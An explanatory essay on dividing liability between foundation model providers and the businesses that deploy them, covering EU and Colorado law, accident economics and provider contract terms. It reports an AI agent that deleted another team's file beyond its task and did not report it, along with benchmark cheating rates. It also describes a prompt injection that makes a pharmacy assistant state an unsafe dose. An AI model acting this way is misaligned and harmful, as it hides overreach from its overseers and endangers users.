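# Allocating liability between foundation model providers and the businesses that deploy them

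## The companies in the chain and the ways each can be made to pay

A foundation model is a large AI model that one company trains and many others build on. The same model may draft letters for a law firm and answer the phones for an airline. Most businesses that use these models could not have trained one themselves, so they buy access from the few companies that can. When a product built this way hurts someone, at least two firms contributed to it, and allocating liability means deciding which of them pays, how much and to whom. Legislatures and courts decide part of this, and the two firms decide another part in the contract under which one buys access from the other.

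### Who is in the chain, and what passes along it

The provider trains the model and supplies it to others. An integrator builds an application on it, and a deployer puts that application to use with its own customers or staff. One business often does both jobs. The end user is the person who types the question and reads the answer. A third party is anyone harmed who has not signed a contract with the provider. This often includes the end user, who may have dealt only with the deployer, as well as people who never used the product. If a mother asks an assistant how much syrup to give her son, the son who drinks it is a third party. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls someone in the son's position the recipient.

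The provider often sells access to its model rather than a copy. The integrator's software sends text to the provider's servers through an application programming interface (API) and receives the model's answer the same way. The provider can swap in a new version or cut a customer off, while the integrator chooses the instructions, the data and the screen that the end user sees. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) sorts supply chains by this kind of control, using seven configurations that a team at the Centre for European Policy Studies identified. With an API, the provider keeps a high level of control over the model's use and can back legal restrictions with technical ones. The integrator may lack the expertise to correct errors in the underlying model.

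When a customer fine-tunes a model by training it further on the customer's own data, some control shifts from the original developer to the customer. More control shifts if the customer gets direct access to the model itself, and the developer then knows less about the result.

Documentation and notices of new versions also have to go down the chain. An annex to the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, covers the documentation that model providers owe to businesses integrating their models, according to the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA, 2024). In the United States, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a law on automated decisions about people, will require developers to describe known limitations to deployers and to give notice of updates likely to change how the system performs. Developers will also have to keep changelogs and version identifiers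 for at least three years.

Failure reports and logs of what the system did can go back up the chain to the model's provider. Brown relays a suggestion from Stanford researchers that users report a model's failures to its developer, much as programmers file bug reports. Records can also help establish, after an accident, which version of the model gave which answer. Brown cites research suggesting that the most important accountability mechanism will be a saved snapshot of the system as it was when the harm occurred. When a business uses a model through an API, only the provider can normally save a snapshot of the model.

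No company in the chain has all the relevant information. According to Reed and colleagues, the firm that trained the model knows its limitations and failure modes but not how customers will use it. The firms that customise it for the settings where harm happens are often smaller and less technically able. The business using the finished product understands its own use best but may not know about faults that others found earlier in the chain. Reed and colleagues conclude that responsibility should depend on each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but that the regulated business using the AI should remain the primary responsible party. (Microsoft, which sells AI services to businesses, funded the project behind the paper.) Economists have a narrower test based on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

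### The same company under different names

Sources use different terms for the companies in the chain. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model and places it on the market under its own name. The company that trains a model and the company that builds an application on it can therefore both be providers, the first of a model and the second of a system. American texts mostly use "developer". Reed and colleagues call the EU's choice unhelpful and use "deployer" for the business in the middle that adapts the model, which differs from the Act's meaning of the word.

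American definitions also overlap. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the US Senate in 2025, defines a developer as a person who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer as a person who uses or operates one. It expressly allows a developer to be a deployer too. Read literally, the definition of deployer even covers a customer using a chatbot at home, since it includes a person's "own personal or commercial use".

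| Role | EU AI Act | American texts | Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Developer | Developer |
| Integrator | Provider of an AI system, or "downstream provider" | Developer, deployer or both, depending on what it builds or changes | Deployer |
| Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Professional user |
| End user at home | Outside the definition of deployer | "Consumer" in Colorado's law | Non-professional user |

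### A fine, a lawsuit and a contract

A regulatory duty, a liability to compensate and a contract term can all apply to the same accident, and people often confuse them. They differ in who can enforce them and who receives the money.

A public authority enforces regulatory duties. A company that breaches one may be fined or ordered to change its conduct, but the injured person doesn't necessarily receive anything. Under liability law, the injured person sues for compensation and has to prove whatever the law requires, such as carelessness or a defect. A contract between two firms usually only moves the cost from one to the other, before or after an authority or a court has assigned it.

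Colorado's law is a useful example because it contains all of these at once. It covers consequential decisions in fields such as hiring, lending and housing, so a chatbot that only answers questions will mostly fall outside it. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the duties to document systems and notify people, so a rejected job applicant cannot sue over a missing notice. A company generally gets sixty days to fix a curable breach.

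The applicant can still sue for discrimination under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws. The Colorado General Assembly has provided that fault in such a suit is divided between developer and deployer according to how much each was to blame. Complying with the notice rules is no defence. A contract clause is void if it indemnifies either firm for damages resulting from its own acts or omissions in breach of those laws, unless it protects a developer that met its documentation duties and whose customer used the system in a way the developer never intended. The firms' other commercial terms remain valid, and both may buy insurance.

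A company can satisfy its regulator and still lose in court, or break a rule and owe no damages because the breach injured nobody. When a breach does cause harm, it can help the claimant's case. The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires courts to presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against that harm. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

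Lawsuits are the least predictable of the three in the United States. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025), a book chapter on American law, lists the obstacles: many statutes and torts require proof of what the defendant knew or intended, evidence is hard to gather, and constitutional protection of speech may shield some model output. The chapter predicts long legal battles, with routes to liability still open.

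### Why the contract stops at the people who signed it

A contract binds people because they agreed to it. The provider and the pharmacy in the example below therefore cannot cap a customer's claim at €100 by a contract between themselves, since the customer neither agreed to the cap nor got anything in return. If they could, any two firms could abolish their duties to everyone else in the same way.

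The US Supreme Court case *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002) is a useful test of how far the principle goes. When Eric Baker applied for a job at the restaurant chain, he agreed to take any employment dispute to private arbitration instead of court. Sixteen days into the job he had a seizure, and the company soon dismissed him. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued in its own name for back pay and damages for Baker. A lower court held that the agency could not seek money for him in court because he had promised to arbitrate. The Supreme Court reversed. The agency had not signed the agreement, and the Court wrote that it "goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty". The State Bar of Michigan quotes this line as one of two main grounds for the decision.

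The case concerned where a claim could be heard, not how much it was worth, and the agency had statutory powers that a private claimant lacks. But on consent, the agency had a harder case than an injured customer suing a provider would, because the money would have gone to a man who had signed the contract. The contract still did not stop the agency.

The customer has very likely clicked "accept" on the deployer's own terms, which form a contract between them. How far that contract can limit her rights depends on the applicable law. For claims under the European Union's product liability directive, no contract term can limit or exclude liability to the injured person, even if that person agreed to it.

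A contract can also change the facts on which an outsider's rights depend, even though it cannot remove those rights. In a discrimination case under Colorado's law, a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. The provider's usage policy, which lists forbidden or restricted uses, may therefore affect whether an outsider has a claim against the provider at all, even though the outsider never saw it.

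The contract's terms bind the provider and the deployer unless a law voids them. Suppose a deployer pays an injured customer €100,000 and the provider was wholly to blame. If the contract caps the provider's liability to the deployer at €20,000 and the cap is valid, the deployer bears the other €80,000, and the customer keeps the full €100,000.

### Five terms for who owes what

A kettle maker that buys its thermostats from another firm is enough to show how the main legal terms fit together.

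Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A thermostat maker is negligent if it skips a heat test that any careful maker would run, and a kettle then boils over and scalds someone. Under strict liability, the maker pays for the scald even if it ran every test, provided that the thermostat was defective. The US Senate bill would make a developer liable both for failing to take reasonable care in design or warnings and for an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care" to avoid the defect. The claimant would still have to prove that the defect existed and caused the harm.

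Joint and several liability lets the injured person recover the whole loss from any one liable party. The scalded customer can collect all €100,000 from the kettle maker, even if the thermostat maker was mostly to blame. She doesn't have to work out each firm's share, and if one firm is bankrupt, the solvent one has to pay its share. The European Union has adopted this rule for defective products. Colorado's law creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits.

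Recourse, which American lawyers usually call contribution, is the right of a party that has paid to recover a share from another liable party. For example, after paying the €100,000, the kettle maker sues the thermostat maker for €70,000 of it. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a specified kind of claim, as when the thermostat maker agrees in the supply contract to pay for any lawsuit over a stuck thermostat. Recourse is generally based on responsibility for the harm, but the terms of an indemnity reflect bargaining power and can leave a blameless firm paying for a careless one. Under either, a company can recover only as much as the other company is able to pay.

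### The pharmacy example

A pharmacy chain offers a medicines assistant on its website. It has not trained its own model. Its software sends each question through an API to a provider's general-purpose model, along with the chain's instructions and any leaflet or web page the assistant has looked up, and displays the answer. The chain is both the integrator and the deployer.

A customer asks a pharmacy's AI assistant how many tablets of a painkiller she can safely take in a day. The assistant's answer is too high, and she follows it and ends up in hospital with liver damage. She accepted the pharmacy's website terms before using the assistant but has no contract with the model provider. The wrong answer can arise in three ways.

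In failure A, the provider has replaced the model version behind the API. The old version gave correct dose limits, and the new one gives wrong ones. The pharmacy has changed nothing.

In failure B, the model hasn't changed since the month before, when it worked properly. The pharmacy has connected an outdated database of patient leaflets and stopped having a pharmacist check answers before customers see them. The model repeats the limit from an old leaflet.

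In failure C, the assistant reads a web page where an unknown outsider has planted hidden text instructing it to state a higher limit, and the model complies. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The provider could have blocked it by making the model better at ignoring instructions inside retrieved pages, or the pharmacy could have done so by restricting the assistant to a list of trusted sites.

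## Which company can prevent the harm at least cost

Either company in the pharmacy example could have stopped the planted text in failure C, so knowing what caused the overdose doesn't settle who should pay for it. *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the law professor Guido Calabresi, argues that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents, of avoiding them, and of running the courts. A precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents raises that total. So the loss should fall on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, because that party will then compare the cost of the precaution with the cost of the accident and choose the smaller.

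Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned this into a test for courts in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). The judge asks only which party was better placed to decide whether a precaution was worth its cost and then to act on that decision. The judge doesn't have to decide whether the precaution was worthwhile. Both parts of the test matter because a provider that could block every question about medicine doses may not know that a pharmacy depends on them, and a pharmacy that knows its answers have become unreliable may be unable to repair the model.

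The test identifies one party, but often both parties should take precautions. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed such cases in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose that a driver can slow down and a pedestrian can look before crossing. If the driver pays for every accident regardless of fault, a pedestrian who cares only about money has no reason to look. Under a negligence rule, the driver slows down to avoid liability, and the pedestrian looks because he bears the losses from any accidents that still happen. Strict liability can also lead both to take care if the driver is not liable when the pedestrian was careless.

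Shavell also distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that careful driving still causes, and so drives too much. Likewise, a provider that has met its standard of care has no financial reason to sell less of its model for risky uses. A deployer that must pay for the remaining harm has a reason to keep the assistant off pages where it is likely to hurt someone.

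### What each company can see and change

A provider chooses the training data and methods, tests the model's general behavior, builds in safeguards and decides when to replace the model with a new version. It can also compare complaints from many deployers, which no single deployer can do. The deployer decides what the product is for, which data to connect, what the software may do without approval, whether a person checks the output and how closely to watch for errors after launch.

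Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, draws much the same line in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a 2026 essay in Fast Company Middle East. In his example of software that summarises doctors' notes, he assigns clinical validation and human review to the medical software company. Other firms could also be candidates. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), which has a section on the least-cost avoider, lists chip designers, cloud companies and data suppliers before the model developer in its chain of firms. A chip designer, though, is not a plausible least-cost avoider for a wrong dose of painkiller.

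In failure B, the pharmacy can plainly prevent the harm at lower cost than the provider, because replacing old leaflets is routine work for a pharmacy and the provider has no particular reason to suspect that a leaflet is out of date.

The provider is probably the cheaper avoider of Failure A, but this case is less clear. The provider could put a few hundred dosage questions to the new version before releasing it. The pharmacy could run the same test in an afternoon if it knew the version had changed, but without notice it would have to run the test every day. Good notice from the provider may therefore make the pharmacy the cheaper avoider.

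In failure C, either precaution largely removes the need for the other. Once the pharmacy restricts the assistant to trusted sites, a model that is better at ignoring planted instructions gives the pharmacy little extra protection. Such a model would still protect the provider's other customers, who may number in the thousands, but the pharmacy has no reason to take that benefit into account.

### How far control reaches down the chain

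*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) tested two limits on what a downstream company can know and do. The experiment on knowledge starts from a hiring tool built from several firms' models. An employer must explain why the tool rejected an applicant but can examine only its own model, so it combines an explanation of that model with the explanations its suppliers pass down.

To test this, the researchers built artificial chains of small neural networks, varying the number of supplier levels behind the final model and the number of suppliers each model had. They generated explanations with LIME, a common method that makes many slight changes to an input, records how the output changes and fits a straight-line approximation. In 50 trials with 100 inputs each, they compared the explanation assembled along the chain with one computed from access to the whole system. The two explanations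 differed more as the chain got longer or wider. A rejected applicant who followed the assembled explanation would also have had to change more to get accepted.

Hopkins and colleagues proved that in a straight chain of suppliers, the error in explanations can grow exponentially with the chain's length. The pharmacy buys directly from its provider, so this problem is mild for it, and the paper's figures on price are more relevant. A downstream company could avoid the problem by querying its supplier's model itself, but a single LIME explanation typically takes hundreds or thousands of queries, which could raise the API bill by several orders of magnitude. The provider can run the same queries in-house. The researchers conclude that if a law requires explanations, either the chain has to stay short or every supplier's explanations have to be very accurate.

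Their other experiment tested what a downstream company can undo. The researchers trained image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds, and penalised some of the base models for treating the birds differently depending on the background. They then fine-tuned the base models under separate fairness penalties, training over 10,000 models in total. A downstream developer could reverse a fairness constraint built into the base model, but the stronger that constraint was, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness the developer could achieve. The developer's own choice of fairness measure made much less difference than the upstream choice.

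Neither experiment used a language model, and the one on birds involved fine-tuning, which the pharmacy hasn't done, so the sizes of these effects shouldn't be applied to a medicines assistant. But the underlying reason still applies: a company can't inspect or reverse what another company controls. Hopkins and colleagues note that an upstream update may break downstream products for the same reason. They also compare the finished product to a blended soup rather than a set of Lego bricks. Once the contributions have mixed, it is hard to trace a failure to one of them, and so to prove whose fault it was.

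Tests that keep the task the same and change only the model give a better idea of how much the provider's part can matter. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often AI agents (models that carry out a job in several steps using software tools) cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports averages of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes a scenario in which an agent, assigned to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

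With the same instructions and the same connected tools, a business could face very different risks depending on which model it bought. The risk can also differ between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a change of version, as in failure A, can matter a great deal.

For failure C, the relevant scores are those for resisting planted instructions, and the models rank quite differently on them. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on the tracker, puts an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 different attempts at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting planted instructions but unremarkable on cheating,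 so a buyer can't rely on a single safety score.

Scores like these show that something the provider controls makes a large difference to the risk. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%), but not nearly wide enough to explain a gap of 62 points. The scores alone don't justify holding the providers with the worst results liable, because a least-cost test also requires the cost of doing better, which Gray Swan didn't measure. They also don't show how much of the cheating a deployer could have caught with narrower permissions or a human check.

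The scores also make it very easy for a deployer to reduce the risk of harm by choosing another model. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that a business hosting its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. Anyone can now look that up for free, so a business that gives unsupervised work to a model with a 62.8% cheating rate would find it hard to put all the blame on the model's provider.

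### Two precautions and one loss

Suppose an assistant has an 8% chance of causing €1,000,000 of harm. The provider can spend €22,000 on better testing, which cuts the chance from 8% to 4%. The deployer can spend €14,000 on a human check, which cuts it from 8% to 5%. If both do so, the chance falls to 1%.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
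| Nobody | €0 | 8% | €80,000 | €80,000 |
| Provider only | €22,000 | 4% | €40,000 | €62,000 |
| Deployer only | €14,000 | 5% | €50,000 | €64,000 |
| Both | €36,000 | 1% | €10,000 | €46,000 |

Neither company is clearly the least-cost avoider here. The deployer's precaution costs less, both overall and per percentage point of risk removed (about €4,700 against €5,500), but the total cost is lower when only the provider acts than when only the deployer does. When both take care, the total is at least €16,000 lower than when either acts alone.

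This comparison initially assumes that each company considers only its own expected costs, can pay whatever it owes and makes no deal with the other. If only the deployer is strictly liable, it pays for the human check, because spending €14,000 saves it €30,000 in expected damages. The provider never owes damages, so it skips the testing, and the total expected cost is €64,000. If only the provider is strictly liable, it does the testing and the deployer skips the €14,000 check, which brings the total to €62,000.

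Splitting the loss equally doesn't help, because the total is again €64,000. The provider's testing would cost €22,000 and reduce the expected harm by €40,000, but the provider would save only half of that, €20,000, so it doesn't test. The deployer does pay €14,000 for a human check, because its half of the benefit is €15,000.

No other fixed split works with these numbers either. Testing is worthwhile for the provider only if it bears more than 55% of the loss, and the human check is worthwhile for the deployer only if it bears more than about 47%. Together, these shares come to slightly more than 100%. If the testing had cost €20,000, assigning 52% of the loss to the provider and 48% to the deployer would have made both companies careful. More generally, a company that pays the full cost of a precaution but gets only part of the benefit will skip some precautions that are worth taking.

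Shavell's negligence rule, with the deployer in the pedestrian's place, makes the provider liable for the entire harm if it was negligent and the deployer liable in all other cases. A provider that skips the testing can expect to pay at least €50,000, so it spends the €22,000 to test. The deployer then bears whatever harm remains. A human check costs €14,000 and reduces that harm from €40,000 to €10,000, so the deployer adds one. The total cost of testing, the human check and the remaining harm falls to €46,000.

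The reverse would work equally well in theory, with the deployer liable for negligence and the provider bearing the rest of the loss. Shavell's point about how much people engage in an activity is a reason to leave the remaining loss with the company that decides how widely to use the assistant, which is normally the deployer. But a negligence rule requires a court to judge a company's care, and it is much easier to prove that a deployer left out a human check than that a provider's internal testing was inadequate.

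Liability may fail to make the provider test its model if injured people can prove its carelessness only some of the time. Suppose the deployer is careful but the provider skips testing that would cost €22,000. The provider then expects to pay €50,000 multiplied by the share of cases in which claimants succeed. If they succeed in fewer than 44% of cases, skipping the tests is cheaper. Since the provider usually holds the test records and old model versions, rules on documentation and disclosure may matter as much as the liability rule itself.

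### Paying the other company to take care

The two companies may also make a deal. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if people can bargain at no cost, they will reach the cheapest arrangement whichever of them the law holds liable. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door, and an English court sided with the doctor. Coase pointed out that the confectioner could still have paid the doctor to put up with the noise. The two would have agreed on a price if the machinery was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor.

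Under strict liability on the deployer alone, the provider did nothing, but the deployer could pay it to test. Testing would cut the deployer's expected damages from €50,000 to €10,000, so the deployer would pay up to €40,000 for it. The provider would accept anything above €22,000, its cost of testing. If they settle on €30,000, the provider gains €8,000. The deployer's expected costs fall from €64,000 to €54,000, made up of the €30,000 payment, its own €14,000 check and €10,000 in expected damages. Both companies now take care, and the total cost is €46,000, the same as under the negligence rule. If the provider were liable instead, it could likewise pay the deployer between €14,000 and €30,000 to carry out the human check.

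The law still has to put the loss on one of the two companies first, because if neither owed the pharmacy's customers anything, they would have no loss to bargain over. The customers could in theory pay an AI company for better testing, but thousands of strangers who each ask one question about painkillers are not going to organise that.

Coase thought that bargaining usually has costs, and much of his article is about what follows from them. In the example, the deal fails if the deployer can't check whether the provider did the testing. The provider could keep the €30,000 and skip the testing, and the deployer would find out only when someone got hurt, if at all. Companies can partly solve this by contracting for things that are easier to check than care itself, such as a test report or thirty days' notice of a new version. Public test results such as Gray Swan's also help, although they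 cover the model in general rather than one pharmacy's questions.

Bargaining also has to cost less than the €18,000 it saves. A big bank with lawyers may well get special terms, but a small business that buys access online generally accepts the provider's standard contract, which the next section covers. The provider's large number of customers is also a problem, because if one round of testing protects a hundred pharmacies, each would prefer that the others pay for it.

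Finally, the liable company must be solvent. For a deployer with only €200,000 to lose, even the €14,000 check is a bad investment, let alone a payment to the provider.

### How a weak rule on the specialist can backfire

In the calculation, a provider with no liability was careless from the start. In practice, providers take some care even when they aren't liable, for instance because safer products sell better, and a rule aimed at their customers could make them take less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) uses a game-theoretic model to show how that could happen.

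The game has a provider, which makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for one market. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to share the revenue. The provider brings the model up to some level of safety at its own expense. The specialist sees that level and either adds more safety or drops out, in which case neither firm earns anything.

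In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Write *b* for the level the provider reaches, *f* for the final level and *s* for the provider's share of the revenue. With the simplest values for prices and costs, the profits are:

- provider: *s* × *f* − *b*²
- specialist: (1 − *s*) × *f* − (*f* − *b*)²

Revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the final product. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

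Suppose the firms share revenue equally. With no regulation, the provider reaches 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25. The provider doesn't want to do less, because if it did nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25 and the provider's revenue would halve.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the level Laufer and colleagues use in their example. The product was already at 0.5, but the rule changes what happens if the provider does nothing. The specialist can no longer stop at 0.25. It has to supply the full 0.49 or leave the market, and it stays because a tiny profit is better than none. The rule therefore lets the provider spend nothing and still collect half the revenue from a product that is nearly as safe as before.

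| Minimum safety level | Provider reaches | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the provider, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is trivial, but the loss can be larger. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the provider stop contributing, and the specialist then only meets the minimum. A minimum of 0.38 would leave the product at 0.38. Minimums above 0.5 raise the final level, though the specialist still contributes more than the provider.

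Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form has some weak minimum for the specialist that backfires, however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also prove that setting minimums for both firms, slightly above what each would have chosen, makes the product safer and both firms richer. Each firm would gladly do more if it could be sure that the other would too, but without a minimum, the specialist, which moves last, does better by stopping early once the provider has spent its money.

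The researchers then added a second quality, performance, and solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer, with different minimums and revenue shares. The minimum again backfired when it was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist. The minimums that benefited both firms constrained them about equally.

Laufer says in the essay that the model, which is a mathematical account of hypothetical firms, doesn't measure any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. Several of its assumptions matter for the pharmacy. It assumes that the price customers pay rises in exact proportion to a product's safety, although people asking about painkillers can hardly judge how safe an assistant is. It also assumes that everyone complies with the rules, and that safety is interchangeable whoever supplies it, so the specialist can fill any gap the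 provider leaves if it spends enough. The experiments by Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some gaps are very expensive for a downstream company to fill. A provider that leaves a gap its customers can't afford to fill loses their business, which should discourage it from leaving such gaps.

A minimum standard also differs from liability in that a specialist can stop once it has met the standard, while a specialist that is liable for harm keeps paying for accidents and so has a reason to go further or buy a better model. The result therefore seems most relevant to regulatory duties and to negligence standards that courts set too low. It is less of an objection to strict liability on deployers, whose weakness in the two-party calculation was just that it gave the provider no reason to start taking precautions.

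### The case for charging the specialist

Laufer thinks it is a mistake to ask which single company is best placed to prevent harm, because a rule for one company changes what the others do. The essay compares such a rule to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers, who might then check less carefully.

In *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, published in The Regulatory Review, Jack Solowey, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes the FAIRR Act. That US Senate bill would have made AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Solowey argues that a broker using a general model is far better placed to avoid violations than the company that trained it, because the broker knows its own business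 and has a compliance team. An amateur investor has no such team, but Solowey says legal advice about one known activity will still usually cost less than a programme designed to catch every violation that any user might commit.

Solowey concedes that always holding the provider liable would make cases simpler and cheaper to run, but thinks the poor incentives would outweigh the saving. Regulators and private claimants would pursue the AI company because it is famous and rich, and it would have to pay when its customers broke the law. Solowey also cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects that AI providers would probably go bankrupt if they were fully liable for everything their models produce. Private securities fraud claims also require an intent to deceive, which the bill would have attributed to the provider automatically.

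The argument about cost is convincing when preventing a failure requires knowledge of the customer's business, as with Failure B or a broker's breach of a trading rule. It is much weaker when the fault is in the model and appears in every customer's product. If a new version starts inventing share prices, a thousand brokers might each spend €14,000 on guarding against it, or €14 million in total. A single repair by the provider might well cost less. Solowey compares the provider with one customer at a time, which leaves out this saving.

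Cowen's warning is also about full liability, whereas the bill had an exception for reasonable steps. That exception makes the bill look closer to a negligence rule, although Solowey reports that Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, interpreted it as strict liability. Much depends on which steps a court would consider reasonable, and testing a new version before release would probably qualify. A duty to anticipate every possible securities violation would very likely cost more than it saved, and Solowey is right to object to it.

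Solowey and Laufer could both be right about the broker. It may be able to stop an illegal trade at the least cost, and a weak rule that applies only to brokers may still lead the provider to test less. It then matters whether the provider has another reason to be careful. A large broker can compare models, demand test results and threaten to take its business elsewhere, which is roughly the bargain Coase had in mind. A small pharmacy can compare the public scores and switch, but it is unlikely to get the provider to change how it tests.

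## Usage terms, disclaimers and liability caps

A small pharmacy that buys access to a model online accepts the provider's standard business terms without negotiating, and those terms largely determine how the two companies split a loss. In a disclaimer, the provider declines to promise something, such as accurate answers. An exclusion rules out liability for whole kinds of loss, such as lost profits, and a liability cap limits the amount the provider owes for the rest. The pharmacy also indemnifies the provider against certain claims. These terms don't bind people outside the contract, such as the woman who took too many painkillers.

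### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

The table compares the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of 23 November 2026. A newer OpenAI agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms and tracks changes to them. In July 2026, ConductAtlas recorded the same exceptions to OpenAI's cap as in the May 2025 version. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* lists 17 June 2025 as the effective date of Anthropic's terms.

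| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | No promise of accuracy, but the service will match its documentation in all material respects | No promise of accuracy |
| Excluded losses | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, except under an indemnity |
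| Cap | What the customer paid in the twelve months before the event | What the customer paid in the previous twelve months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and the customer's bills | Indemnities |
| Reviewing output | The customer alone must evaluate accuracy and suitability | The customer must evaluate suitability, including where human review is appropriate, and must warn its users to check facts |
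| Customer indemnifies provider for claims related to | Use in breach of the agreement, the customer's applications, or customer content | Inputs and data from the customer or its users, or use in breach of the usage policy, service-specific terms or restrictions on copying, reselling and competing |

The biggest difference, shown in the last row, is that OpenAI's customers must cover any outsider's claim related to their applications. That would include nearly any lawsuit a patient brings against OpenAI over the pharmacy's assistant. OpenAI has also widened this obligation by replacing the customer's input, the term used in its older *Business Terms*, with "customer content", which those older terms defined as input and output together. Under that definition, the pharmacy also covers claims about the model's answers.

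Both contracts cap each side's liability but exempt indemnities from the cap, which favors the provider because its indemnity is narrower. The provider indemnifies the customer only against claims that its service or, in some cases, the output infringes intellectual property. The customer's indemnity can also cover a patient's claim for an injury such as liver damage. In such a case, the customer may owe the provider an unlimited amount, while the provider owes the customer a year's fees at most.

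Businesses may not get much better terms by switching model providers. Cohere also caps its liability at twelve months' fees and excludes indirect losses, according to ConductAtlas. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* reports that kind of exclusion on 292 of 352 platforms. Consumers get even less, since OpenAI's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, cap liability at twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. Someone who uses the service for free can therefore recover at most $100.

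### How a usage policy shifts risk

Both providers make their usage policies part of the contract, which makes the policies binding rather than advisory. A customer that uses the model for a prohibited purpose therefore breaches the contract as well as the policy.

The provider can then suspend the service. Anthropic may do so as soon as it reasonably believes that a customer, or one of the customer's users, is breaking the policy, and it is not liable for the resulting losses. A customer in breach also loses some of its protection. OpenAI's terms normally exclude both sides' liability for indirect losses, but a customer that has broken the restrictions on use cannot rely on that exclusion. Anthropic's promise to defend a customer against intellectual property claims does not cover a claim to the extent that it arises from the customer's breach.

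Finally, the breach triggers the customer's indemnity, which has no cap. Under Anthropic's terms, the pharmacy is also responsible for what its users do, so if a stranger gets the medicines assistant to help with something forbidden, the pharmacy could have to pay for the resulting lawsuit against Anthropic.

Some rules allow a risky use only under certain conditions. OpenAI bars customers from processing "Protected Health Information", the term in US privacy law for identifiable patient records, unless they have signed a separate healthcare addendum. An American pharmacy that connects its prescription records without signing the addendum breaches the terms from the first question, even if every answer is correct.

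Human review is another such condition. Anthropic makes the customer responsible for deciding where a person should review output before anyone uses or shares it, so a pharmacy that removes its pharmacist's check has to defend that decision. The customer must also tell its users to check factual statements independently before relying on them. This warning is awkward for a medicines assistant, because people use one to find out a dose they don't know.

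Breaking these two duties can lead to suspension, but it isn't on Anthropic's list of triggers for the indemnity. If the usage policy required a pharmacist to approve each answer, skipping the check would trigger the indemnity too. Whether a breach triggers the indemnity therefore depends on which document contains the rule. Anthropic can also change which breaches trigger the indemnity by changing its terms on thirty days' notice.

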